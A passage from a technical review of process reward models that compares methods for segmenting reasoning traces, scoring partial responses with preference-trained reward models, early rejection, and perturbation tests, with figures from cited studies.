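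Cutting a trace at words such as "wait" or "alternatively" depends on the policy writing such a word at each change of direction. An older variant cuts at explicit labels such as "Step 1", but *PRPO* (2026) points out that this works poorly with models that were never trained to write them. The best measurement of the marker-word method comes from *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which compared a list of transition words with a reference segmentation by GPT-5 Mini on 545 traces from one reasoning model answering hard science questions. The word list produced 62 segments per trace on average. Of these, 91.5 per cent matched the reference, 8.4 per cent should have been split further, and fewer than 0.1 per cent were split too finely. Most errors are missed splits by design, because the program merges very short pieces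 to keep an argument of the form "First ... so ..." together.

However, GPT-5 Mini also helped choose the transition words, so the two segmentations are not independent, and their agreement does not show that either found the real steps. The list is specific to one model, and the test did not include code. The method also causes a problem for scoring, because a policy that does not detect its own mistake is unlikely to write "wait" after it. In the cookie passage, the wrong product is in the same segment as the correct line before it and the wrong division after it.

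### Cutting where the policy is uncertain

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With P(v) for the probability of token v, the entropy at position t is

    H_t = -Σ_v P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Entropy cuts place boundaries where it is high, on the assumption that a policy is most uncertain where its reasoning could go in different directions. This method doesn't rely on formatting in the trace, but it does need the policy's token probabilities, which developers don't have if they see only the text from another company's model.

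*More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest test, EDU-PRM, which cuts wherever the entropy exceeds 1.0, ignoring brackets and similar symbols. If the logarithm is natural, 1.0 is the entropy of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so it would not produce a cut.

At each cut, the policy continues with each of its two most likely tokens, then always takes the most likely token until the next cut, which produces a tree of solutions. Each segment's label comes from the final answers of the solutions that pass through it, so one procedure supplies both the boundaries and the rollouts. But the labels can differ from the policy's success probability, because the policy follows both tokens at every cut, however unlikely the second one is.

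Cao and colleagues applied this to 7,500 MATH problems, with up to 100 solutions each, and got 1.42 million training examples. A 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on them judged 88.4 per cent of the MATH solutions in ProcessBench correctly, compared with 87.8 per cent for a Qwen PRM of the same size trained on far more step-level data. Cao's PRM reached 94.2 per cent on the GSM8K solutions and 77.2 per cent on those from OlympiadBench. These figures count verdicts on whole solutions, so they cannot be compared with the ProcessBench F1 scores in the previous section and do not measure whether entropy cuts help to locate a mistake. In best-of-N, the PRM led the strongest alternatives by up to 3.7 points on MATH and 5.7 on OlympiadBench. Two of those alternatives, Math-Shepherd and a PRM based on tree search, used the same problems and base model but differed in sampling and labelling as well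 as in where they cut the traces.

The same branching can generate answers at test time. With the PRM choosing among the branches, it solved 57.4 per cent of MATH problems using 2,988 tokens on average. Ordinary random sampling solved 57.2 per cent using 4,338 tokens. Lowering the threshold from 2.4 to 0.8 raised accuracy from 49.4 to 58.1 per cent and the average token count from 1,880 to 3,047. A lower threshold creates more branches as well as more boundaries, so the gain may come entirely from the extra search.

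Cao and colleagues found that the words at the branch points were mostly function words and connectives such as "then", "if", "thus" and "so", and took this as support for the idea that uncertainty marks the boundaries between steps of an argument. But a policy can be unsure whether to write "thus" or "so" while being certain of what it will write next, so entropy can be high where the choice makes no difference. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) call this the "trap of synonyms" in *RREDCoT*. *TRACES* adds that cutting where entropy is high often separates equations that belong together.

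Two variants try to control where the cuts fall. *PRPO* cuts at the k highest entropy peaks instead of using a threshold, and keeps the cuts at least a set number of tokens apart. This fixes the number of segments and rules out very short ones. It may also help in training, because a policy's entropy can fall as it learns, and a fixed threshold would then give fewer cuts. Ielanskyi and colleagues start from ordinary text boundaries, such as line breaks, and repeatedly merge the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains. This avoids cuts in the middle of a line, but any faults in the formatting carry over to the segments.

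### Asking a model to mark the boundaries

A language model can segment a trace by meaning, using a prompt that defines a step. This requires an extra generation about as long as the trace, which *Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* avoided by using its word list. Wang and colleagues also found that, on long traces, the boundaries change when the same model segments the same trace again, and that the model may alter the text while copying it. A segmenter that works on finished traces also can't be used for guided search, which needs each boundary as soon as the policy reaches it.

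StepWiser, a system from Xiong and colleagues at Meta, avoids the delay by training the policy to mark its own segments, which they call chunks. The team sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems and kept up to four correct ones per problem. They then had a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, divide each solution into chunks. They instructed it to make each chunk continuous, with one clear purpose, and to end it where the reasoning enters a new phase, such as the move from solving to checking. The model made eight attempts per solution, and the team kept only those that reproduced the original text exactly. They fine-tuned the policy on these attempts to write a tag at the start and end of each chunk.

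The tags did not make the policy worse. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 73.3 per cent of 500 MATH problems both before and after. Its solutions averaged 6.8 chunks, compared with 9.9 blank-line segments. The examples were all correct solutions, so none showed how to mark a mistake and its correction. The method also requires access to the policy's weights.

To label the chunks, Xiong and colleagues ran 16 rollouts from the end of each one and tried three rules. Write q_t for the share of rollouts that succeed after chunk t:

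    absolute:    positive if q_t > 0
    ratio:       positive if q_t / q_(t-1) > γ
    effective:   positive if q_t + α(b_t - b_(t-1)) > 0,
                 where b_t = 1 - (1 - q_t)^4

The absolute rule is the hard label from Math-Shepherd. The ratio rule, with γ at 0.7 or 0.8, marks a chunk negative if it loses too large a share of the earlier success rate. In the effective rule, b_t is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and α is 0.4 or 0.8. The mistake "12 × 8 = 86" from the previous section lowered the success probability from 0.90 to 0.50, a ratio of 0.56, so the ratio rule marks it negative, while the other two mark it positive. With α at 0.8, the effective rule would mark it negative only if the probability fell to about 0.25.

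These labels depend on where the trace is cut. If the mistake and its correction are in the same chunk, the probability goes from 0.90 to 0.97 and the ratio rule marks the whole chunk positive. Short chunks can also hide a slow decline. If five consecutive chunks each keep 85 per cent of the success rate, they all pass at γ = 0.8, but a single chunk with the same text would fail because it keeps only 44 per cent.

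The scorer is a language model. It receives the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It is trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded when its verdict matches the rollout label. It is prompted to decide whether the new chunk contains a mistake, so this scorer, too, has to learn to judge validity from labels that measure success.

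Even so, the judge was good at finding mistakes. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 61.9 on ProcessBench with the effective rule, compared with 39.7 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels. The PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on filtered labels scored higher, at 73.5. With the ratio rule, the judge scored 60.5, and removing the written analysis lowered this to 47.9. Leaving out a step that balanced positive and negative examples also lowered the score, because the judge then approved too much. In the smaller version, replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a fixed set of the judge's own successful analyses cut the score from 36.2 to 23.1.

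Xiong and colleagues also used the judge during generation. The policy writes one chunk at a time, and when the judge rejects a chunk, the policy tries again from the same point, up to five times. Averaged over two mathematics test sets, accuracy rose from 57.4 to 63.3 per cent with the ratio rule. The ordinary classifier reached 61.3 per cent here, so about two thirds of the gain did not need a judge that reasons. When the judge instead chose solutions for further fine-tuning, the resulting policy solved 63.0 per cent of problems, compared with 60.9 per cent when solutions were chosen by their final answers alone. Labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors, and training the judge took another five.

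The team repeated the experiment with blank-line segments, using the version with 1.5 billion parameters. The numbers are average ProcessBench scores:

| Labels and training | Blank lines | Self-marked chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule, classifier | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Absolute rule, reasoning judge | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Ratio rule, classifier | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Ratio rule, reasoning judge | 31.0 | 36.2 |

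Self-marked chunks helped the reasoning judge by 4 to 5 points and made no difference to the classifier. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to noise from uninformative segments. The chunks also cut the number of segments to label from 5.5 to 3.5 million, which is useful regardless of accuracy. But each row compares two judges trained separately, on different segments with different labels. ProcessBench's steps are already marked, so both judges scored the same segments in the test. The comparison is therefore about which segments are best to train on, and it doesn't show how much a given judge's scores change when the cuts move.

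Xiong and colleagues left reasoning models out of this work because they lacked the compute. They report that splitting at blank lines cuts the traces of most open reasoning models into more than 150 segments of only about 30 tokens each, and they expect self-marking to help most on these models.

### Experiments that move only the boundaries

No published experiment seems to have scored the same finished traces with the same trained PRM while changing only the step boundaries, so claims about the direct effect of segmentation rest more on argument than measurement. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which cuts at blank lines, acknowledges that validation of segmentation methods "remains limited". It justifies cutting there by citing PRM800K, whose human-labelled steps were separated by line breaks. But Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned the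 model that generated those steps to write one step per line, so PRM800K's format is weak evidence for how to segment traces from models without that training.

The closest experiment is in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), which varied the boundaries in guided search on mathematics problems:

| Boundaries | Segments per solution | Accuracy (per cent) |
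|---|---|---|
| 64-token budget | 9.3 | 73.0 |
| 128-token budget | 4.9 | 77.2 |
| Blank lines | 7.2 | 79.9 |

Cutting every 64 tokens gave the search the most selections but the lowest accuracy, so the number of selections cannot explain the result. Segment length is also an unlikely explanation. The fixed budgets imply solutions of about 600 tokens, so segments cut at blank lines would average about 85 tokens, which is between the two budgets. The most likely cause is therefore the position of the cuts. The loss of 6.9 points at 64 tokens is larger than most of the best-of-N differences between PRMs in the previous section.

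The experiment still does not isolate the scorer's error. In guided search, each choice changes what the policy writes next, so the three rows come from different traces. Candidates cut at a fixed length are also harder to compare fairly, because one may stop just before a result and another just after it. If the PRM was trained on steps separated by blank lines, as many are, the advantage of cutting there may come more from matching that training than from the blank lines themselves. The paper's second test, on conversational answers scored for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, gave smaller differences. For helpfulness, cutting at both sentence and paragraph ends scored 0.671, compared with 0.662 for sentence ends alone and 0.646 for paragraph ends alone.

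## Using a reward model trained on preferences to score prefixes

Many developers already have a reward model trained on preference data, and it can score the prefix at each boundary of a trace as readily as a complete response. But the preference loss depends only on the scores of complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model can minimise this loss while giving prefixes arbitrary scores. In their example, a model gives 0 to every prefix and a meaningful score only to the complete response. This model can rank complete responses perfectly, but using its scores to guide generation token by token has no effect until the last token.

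Real networks have less freedom in scoring prefixes than the theorem allows, because they use the same weights to score prefixes and complete responses. The score of a nearly finished response will therefore usually resemble the final one. The theorem shows only that training doesn't guarantee useful prefix scores, so their usefulness has to be measured.

To score unfinished reasoning, a reward model trained on preferences must generalize both from complete to partial text and from judging helpfulness to judging reasoning. Most experiments test only one of these. A model could rank half-written chat replies well but be unable to judge arithmetic, or it could pick the better of two finished proofs but give meaningless scores to their first halves.

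### Score consistency

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, propose a standard for the transfer to partial text. A scorer r has score consistency if, for any two responses y¹ and y² to a prompt x and every cut t,

    r(x, y¹) ≥ r(x, y²)   implies   r(x, y¹ up to t) ≥ r(x, y² up to t)

Their theorem is that guided search with a consistent scorer can find the response that the scorer rates highest, whether it proceeds by tokens, chunks or sentences. The proof is by induction. If y* is the best response, its first segment scores at least as high as any other first segment, so the search picks it, and the same argument applies at each later segment. (The theorem concerns only what the scorer rates highest, which may differ from what people prefer.)

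Xie and colleagues then tested existing reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant in which people marked the better of two replies. The models gave the preferred reply's prefix the higher score in 57 per cent of pairs when prefixes were 5 tokens long, and in 60 per cent when they were 50 tokens long. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. The researchers compare these figures with an ideal of 100 per cent and conclude that the models lack score consistency.

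That ideal is too high, partly because the test doesn't match the definition. The definition compares a model's prefix scores with its own final scores, while the test compares them with human labels. If a perfectly consistent scorer disagrees with the label on a complete pair, it also disagrees on the prefixes, and the test counts this as a failure. The scorer's accuracy on complete replies is therefore the ceiling for its accuracy on prefixes. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained three reward models on HH-RLHF and measured accuracies of 70.8 to 72.3 per cent on complete replies. Xie and colleagues tested different models, but if the ceiling is similar, 60 per cent is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

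Five tokens may also contain almost nothing to judge. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the truncated replies in place of humans, the verdicts matched the dataset's labels less than 45 per cent of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65 per cent at 50. The rate at 5 tokens is probably below chance because some pairs have identical openings, and the formula counts a tie as a disagreement. The reward models agreed with these judges more than 65 per cent of the time at every length. They seem to score the text so far much as a reader would, and their scores seem to predict little about how the reply will end.

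The definition itself has a deeper problem, which the cookie problem can illustrate. Suppose a scorer gives these three complete solutions the following scores, and the two openings are equally long:

| Opening | Rest of the solution | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" | correct and well explained | 3 |
| "4 × 24 = 96" | correct but unexplained | 2 |
| "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" | wrong multiplication, wrong answer | 1 |

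Because 3 is more than 2, consistency requires the "8 dozen" opening to score at least as high as the "96" opening. Because 2 is more than 1, it also requires the "96" opening to score at least as high as the "8 dozen" opening, so the two must tie. The same holds for any two openings of equal length whose ranges of final scores overlap. Nearly every sensible opening can lead to a good or a bad ending, so a scorer that was consistent over all possible responses would give nearly all openings the same score and could not guide a search. Even a model that gives every prefix 0 meets the definition. With such ties, the theorem holds only if the search happens to break every tie in favour of the best response.

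### Retraining on truncated pairs

The obvious remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a preference pair to the same number of tokens, keep the original label, and apply the usual preference loss to the shortened pair.

When two responses are truncated to their openings, p and p', the original preference label may be wrong for the new pair, since nobody compared the openings. But averaged over many pairs, these labels give the score a definite meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, sigmoid(r(p) - r(p')) equals the probability that a response beginning with p beats one beginning with p' in the dataset. If responses beginning with p win three out of four of these comparisons, r(p) is higher than r(p') by log 3, or about 1.1. An ORM similarly turns outcome labels into success probabilities, but its continuations come from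 the policy instead of the preference dataset.

The frequencies in that dataset can be misleading. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, gives a counterexample to the group's own method. The best response to a prompt shares its opening with two poor ones, and the dataset compares each of the three with a middling response. The shared opening wins one comparison and loses two, so it gets the lower score, and a search guided by the scores discards it and can't reach the best response.

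An alternative is to train the scorer to predict the average final score when the policy continues from the prefix, which is the counterpart of success probability for preferences. In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues object to this target as well. Suppose one prefix leads to final scores of 6 and -6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the prefix with the best possible ending again gets the lower score. Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix should instead get the score of its best possible continuation, and that this score shouldn't depend on the policy, because the developer is trying to improve the policy.

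Which target is right depends on what happens after the choice:

| Value of the opening | Endings worth 6 or -6 | Ending worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One continuation, on average | 0 | 4 |
| Best of two continuations, on average | 3 | 4 |
| Best of three continuations, on average | 4.5 | 4 |
| Best possible continuation | 6 | 4 |

A developer who will sample only one continuation should choose the safe opening, but one who can sample three and recognise the best should choose the risky one. For reasoning, the best-continuation target has the further drawback of giving almost every prefix the top score, because some continuation will correct almost any mistake. The hard rollout label has the same problem to a lesser degree.

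FaRMA, a 2025 method, trains the score of each prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. It also scores every possible next token in one pass, whereas earlier methods run the reward model once per candidate. On a summarisation dataset, this cut the average generation time from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds.

Xie and colleagues also retrain on truncated pairs, but they filter them first. Their method, SP-PRM, cuts each pair at a few random points and passes the truncated pairs to a second, usually larger reward model. It drops a pair if this reference model scores the rejected response's prefix higher, and weights the others by 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's implied preference. A pair with a score gap of 2 gets a weight of 2.7, while a pair with almost no gap gets 1.4. The retrained model scored the preferred response's prefix higher in just over 55 per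 cent of HH-RLHF pairs at 5 tokens and about 65 per cent at 50. The gain at 50 tokens is substantial if the highest achievable accuracy is near 71 per cent.

The filter turned out to be essential. The figures below show how often GPT-4 rated a reply at least as good as the unguided policy's, when the search chose among 30-token chunks:

| Scorer | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
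| Retrained on unfiltered truncated pairs | 64.7 | 62.0 |
| Retrained on filtered and weighted pairs | 74.3 | 70.3 |

Across six selection methods and two policies, unfiltered retraining did worse than no retraining in 11 of 12 cases, and filtered retraining did better in 11 of 12. The unfiltered result conflicts with the 2024 results of Rashid and colleagues, whose unfiltered retraining beat direct use of a complete-response scorer on three text-generation tasks. Filtering may help because many openings carry no sign of which reply will win, so their labels are close to random. However, the filter's reference model learned from complete responses and has to judge prefixes, which is the same transfer that the paper criticises.

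### Reward models that score every token

Another approach builds the prefix score into the model's design. *GenARM* (2024) introduced the autoregressive reward model, a language model π_r whose log probabilities serve as rewards. *PARM* (2025) writes the total as

    r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is everything before token t. Training applies a preference loss to the totals of complete responses, as usual, but the sum can stop at any token and so gives every prefix a score. To guide a policy, the decoder combines the policy's probability for each candidate token with the reward model's.

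This design rules out the model that gives 0 to every prefix. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all complete responses that begin with it, so its score follows from theirs:

    score of prefix = log Σ e^(r(x, y)),   summed over every response y that begins with the prefix

The result behaves like a soft maximum. Apart from a constant shared by all responses, an opening with endings worth 6 and -6 gets 6.0, and an opening with a single ending worth 4 gets 4. The result also rises with the number of endings, so an opening with eight endings worth 4 each gets 6.1.

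The formula determines prefix scores only if the scores of all complete responses are known, but a preference dataset compares very few responses to each prompt. How the network divides credit among tokens therefore depends on how it generalises. *GenARM* gives qualitative evidence of this division by showing the token rewards that a model trained on harmlessness preferences assigns to one harmless and one harmful response. *PARM* and *UniARM* (2026) extend the approach to several objectives whose relative weights the user sets.

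A prefix's score also can't rise as the prefix grows, because each new token adds a log probability, which is never positive. A correction such as "Check: 12 × 8 = 96" can at best leave the score unchanged. This doesn't matter when a decoder compares candidate tokens at the same position, but it makes the scores unsuitable for comparing a short attempt with a long one.

### From helpfulness to reasoning

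The transfer from helpfulness to reasoning is easiest to measure on complete answers, where truncation has no effect. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. They tested the scorers on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, which has separate categories for chat, difficult chat, reasoning and safety. The ordinary preference-trained model was about 73 to 74 per cent accurate on the held-out pairs, level with the best alternatives. On RewardBench as a whole, it did worse than a model trained to write out its reasoning before choosing, which reached 81.9 per cent.

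In the same paper, an ordinary preference-loss model trained on UltraInteract scored about 94 per cent on held-out pairs but below chance on RewardBench's reasoning category. UltraInteract consists of mathematics, code and logic problems, so this result shows poor transfer from one set of reasoning problems to another and doesn't measure transfer from helpfulness. It also shows that high accuracy on familiar reasoning can come from features that are useless or harmful elsewhere. The model that wrote out its reasoning scored 90.2 per cent on the held-out pairs and 87.2 per cent on the RewardBench category. Without any such training, the same language model scored 76.6 per cent on that category when prompted to act as a judge.

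Lin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the preference data. They trained the same 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2B, on three datasets and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data | Accuracy on RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 75.3 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 83.0 |

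All three versions beat chance, so general preference training does give a model some ability to judge reasoning. But the result varies by 21 points depending on the training data, and accuracy on held-out pairs predicts it poorly. The Arena model scored higher than the HH-RLHF model on held-out pairs but 8 points lower on reasoning. The datasets differ in size, who labelled them and what they cover. UltraFeedback draws its prompts from many instruction datasets, which may include reasoning problems, so its lead may come partly from training on such problems. Lin and colleagues say that the effect on reasoning needs further study.

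Both studies compare finished answers, but the GSM8K experiment by Xie and colleagues also needs scores for unfinished ones. They used an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model to guide two Llama policies, then repeated the test after fine-tuning the reward model on pairs of truncated mathematics solutions. GPT-4 marked a solution as correct only if it found no error in the steps or the answer.

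| Selection method | 1B policy, original scorer | 1B policy, fine-tuned scorer | 3B policy, original scorer | 3B policy, fine-tuned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token, greedy | 45.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| Token by token, beam search | 54.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| 30-token chunks | 57.5 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Best of 8 complete solutions | 50.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| Best of 16 complete solutions | 63.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

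Without a scorer, the policies reached 54.0 and 61.5 per cent. With the original scorer, the greedy method, which commits to a single token each time, lowered these figures by 8.5 and 6.5 points. The same method had slightly improved chat replies, though with a different reward model. Beam search, which keeps eight attempts in parallel, did slightly better than no guidance. Chunk search, which applies guidance every 30 tokens, helped more, but less than choosing among 16 complete solutions, even though it compares up to 64 candidates at each step.

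Fine-tuning raised accuracy in every row, but training on prefixes can't explain all of the improvement. Best-of-N scores only finished solutions, yet with eight samples it gained 10.5 and 6 points from fine-tuning, at least as much as chunk search did. The fine-tuning data consisted entirely of mathematics pairs, so additional training on mathematics could explain the improvement by itself. A version fine-tuned on the same pairs without truncation would separate the two effects. Every accuracy is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of only 200 problems. The standard error of each figure would then be about 3.5 points, too large to conclude much from the smaller differences.

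### Early rejection

Work on early rejection seems to contradict these doubts, because it relies on partial scores and saves a great deal of computation. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) start with more responses than the processor's memory could hold if all of them ran to completion. Whenever memory is about to run out, a reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the program stops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. It returns the finished response with the highest score.

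In one example, they sampled 1,000 responses to a single prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were clearly correlated. Stopping every response that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual best response would have saved about 85 per cent of the tokens without losing that response. That threshold can't be known in advance, so the method drops a fixed fraction of responses instead. On general instructions, the method reached reward scores on one processor that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match. When it dropped half the responses each time, its outputs had an average win rate of 66.2 per cent against best-of-120, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 62.9 per cent for best-of-3,840.

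This success is compatible with the 60 per cent agreement on HH-RLHF because early rejection is a much easier task. The scorer compares many responses to one prompt, some of them obviously bad, and only has to avoid discarding all the good ones. The 256-token prefixes were also five times as long as the longest in the HH-RLHF figures above. In addition, the partial scores are compared with the same model's final scores, so any bias common to both raises the correlation. Sun and colleagues note that the correlation probably varies between prompts, and that a model trained to predict the expected final score would suit the task better. Their evidence supports using preference-trained reward models on partial responses to general instructions, but it does not cover reasoning.

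*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematics, but with PRMs, which are already trained to score prefixes at step boundaries. The method scores each candidate step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and completes only the highest-scoring quarter. The score after 32 tokens had a correlation of 0.78 with the same PRM's score for the full step, and the correlation exceeded 0.9 after 64 tokens.

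Partial and final scores correlate partly because they share text. Cheshmi and colleagues consider a simple model in which every token adds an independent random amount to the score. The correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L is then sqrt(τ/L), or 0.71 halfway through, even though the first half carries no information about the second. For two PRMs, the measured fits at the halfway point correspond to correlations of about 0.79 and 0.85, which are higher than 0.71 but much closer to it than to zero. None of these figures measures how well the partial score predicts whether the answer is correct.

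They also derive a bound on the risk of rejecting the best of N candidates:

    Pr(best candidate rejected) ≤ (N - 1) e^(-Δ² / 4σ²)

Here σ measures the noise and Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best candidate and any other. The derivation assumes that the candidate that will finish best already has the highest expected partial score, which is the point in doubt. The bound is also weak when candidates are close. With 64 candidates, it guarantees a risk below 1 per cent only if the gap is at least 5.9 times σ. A gap that large is rare, although losing the best candidate to a close second does little harm.

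The paper reports savings of 1.4 to 9 times in computation without loss of performance, but its own tables include clear losses. These are the accuracies on 500 MATH problems with Math-Shepherd's PRM:

| Policy and number of candidates | No early rejection | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 46.2 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 51.4 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
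| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.1 |

Rejecting candidates after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in every row. Rejecting them after 128 tokens lowered Llama's accuracy by less than a point and raised Qwen's by 3.5 to 7.3 points. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains to the removal of weak candidates, which makes room for new ones. But if the partial score were only a noisy copy of the full-step score, selecting by it should do slightly worse than selecting by the original. The gains therefore suggest that the PRM's full-step scores were not especially good for selecting Qwen's candidates. Waiting longer didn't always help. With a smaller PRM and 64 candidates, Llama's accuracy on SAT mathematics problems was 45.6 per cent without early rejection, 44.6 with rejection after 64 tokens and 39.5 after 128.

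Early rejection is safest when the candidates answer the same prompt, the cut comes late enough for real differences to appear, and the program discards only clear failures. It also needs a task in which attempts that start badly usually end badly. Cheshmi and colleagues say this may not hold for code written with backtracking, and long reasoning with corrections has the same structure. In the earlier cookie example, the policy still reached the right answer half the time after writing "12 × 8 = 86". If a scorer correctly marked that line down, the program would discard the attempt before the policy could correct the error.

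## Testing a process reward model on altered traces

If the wrong solutions in a test set are also the badly written ones, a PRM that rewards good writing will appear to detect errors. To find out what a score depends on, a developer can take a trace whose correctness is known, change one thing in it and score it again. The score should stay about the same after a harmless change, such as a restated step, and fall after a damaging one, such as a wrong number. The effect of removing text is harder to interpret, because whether the score should change depends on what the scorer is meant to measure.

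### Removing part of the input

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed different parts of the input to see which ones matter. They tested two PRMs from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an ORM and a PRM built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They sampled 32 solutions per question and used the score at the last step as the score for the whole solution. Then they scored each solution again without the question, without the first half of its steps, without the second half, or with only the final answer left. They also paired the solution with a different question, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

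With the smaller Skywork PRM, removing the question changed the scores least, and keeping only the final answer changed them most. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly measure whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

But a score can correctly change when a trace is truncated. Suppose a policy writes "12 × 8 = 86" in the cookie problem, never corrects it and gives a wrong answer. If it still had a 0.5 chance of recovering at the halfway point, a perfect estimate of success probability would be 0.5 for the first half and 0 for the whole trace, so removing the second half should change the score by 0.5. Xu and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the two scores, which does not separate justified changes from unjustified ones. A small change can also be justified when the question is removed, because most of the cookie solution's arithmetic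 can be checked without the question.

The best-of-N experiment is easier to judge, because the selected solution is either right or wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy generated 16 solutions per problem, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy generated eight. The scorer received the altered input, and its top-ranked complete solution counted as the answer. The figures are average accuracies on four mathematics test sets.

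| Input to the scorer | Qwen policy, Skywork 1.5B | Qwen policy, Skywork 7B | Llama policy, ORM | Llama policy, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer, one solution | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full input | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Without the first half | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Without the second half | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
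| With a different question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

The first column supports few conclusions, because even with the full input, choosing with the PRM gains only 2.1 points over a single solution. On the 500 MATH problems with eight samples, the same PRM chose better when any part of the input was missing (86.4 to 87.0 per cent) than when it had the full input (84.6 per cent), but that difference must be noise.

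The Llama columns are more informative. Removing the question lowered the ORM's 10.4-point gain by 3.0 points and the PRM's 8.2-point gain by 1.9, so the question does matter. Substituting a different question eliminated the gain, as it should, because none of the solutions answers the new question. A perfect scorer would rate them all low and choose among them at random.

The row without the second half is directly relevant to scoring unfinished reasoning, because the scorers received neither the answer nor the steps leading up to it. Even so, with the Llama policy the ORM kept 75 per cent of its gain and the PRM kept 60 per cent. With the Qwen policy, both lost almost all of their gain. This is probably because Llama, the weak policy, makes many of its mistakes early, while Qwen, the strong one, mostly fails late or on problems where the first half looks fine.

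### Comparing prefix scores with rollouts

A fairer test of a prefix score compares it with how often the policy succeeds when it continues from that prefix. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions per question and ran eight rollouts from every step of each solution. They compared the share of successful rollouts with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on filtered labels. Their main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two.

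Across six policies, the Brier score ranged from 0.10 to 0.24 on MATH problems and from 0.19 to 0.41 on AIME problems. Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, and the PRM exceeded 0.25 on AIME for four of the six policies. Nearly all of the AIME error came from PRM scores that were too high. Li and colleagues stress that the success share is only an estimate, but estimating it from eight rollouts adds at most 0.03 to the expected Brier score, so noise in the rollouts explains little of the error.

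Part of the overestimate is unavoidable, because success depends on the policy and the PRM has no information about which policy will continue the trace. Another part arises because this PRM was trained to find wrong steps rather than predict success, so it should score an error-free prefix highly even on a problem the policy will almost certainly fail.

Whether this matters depends on the use. Best-of-N and guided search need only the correct order, which survives if every score is too high in the same way. Deciding when to stop sampling needs the actual probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed to get at least one success with probability C is

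    n = log(1 - C) / log(1 - p)

For C = 0.99, this gives 2 attempts at p = 0.9 and 44 at p = 0.1. If a PRM outputs 0.9 when the true value is 0.1, sampling would therefore stop after two attempts, with a 19 per cent chance of success. Park and colleagues observed this early stopping with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. When the unadjusted PRM set the number of samples, up to a limit of 64, the policy made about one attempt per MATH problem and solved 22.8 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent with all 64 attempts. After they fine-tuned the PRM on rollouts from 500 training problems, the same rule used 64 per cent of the samples and solved 46.2 per cent.

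### Padding and reordering

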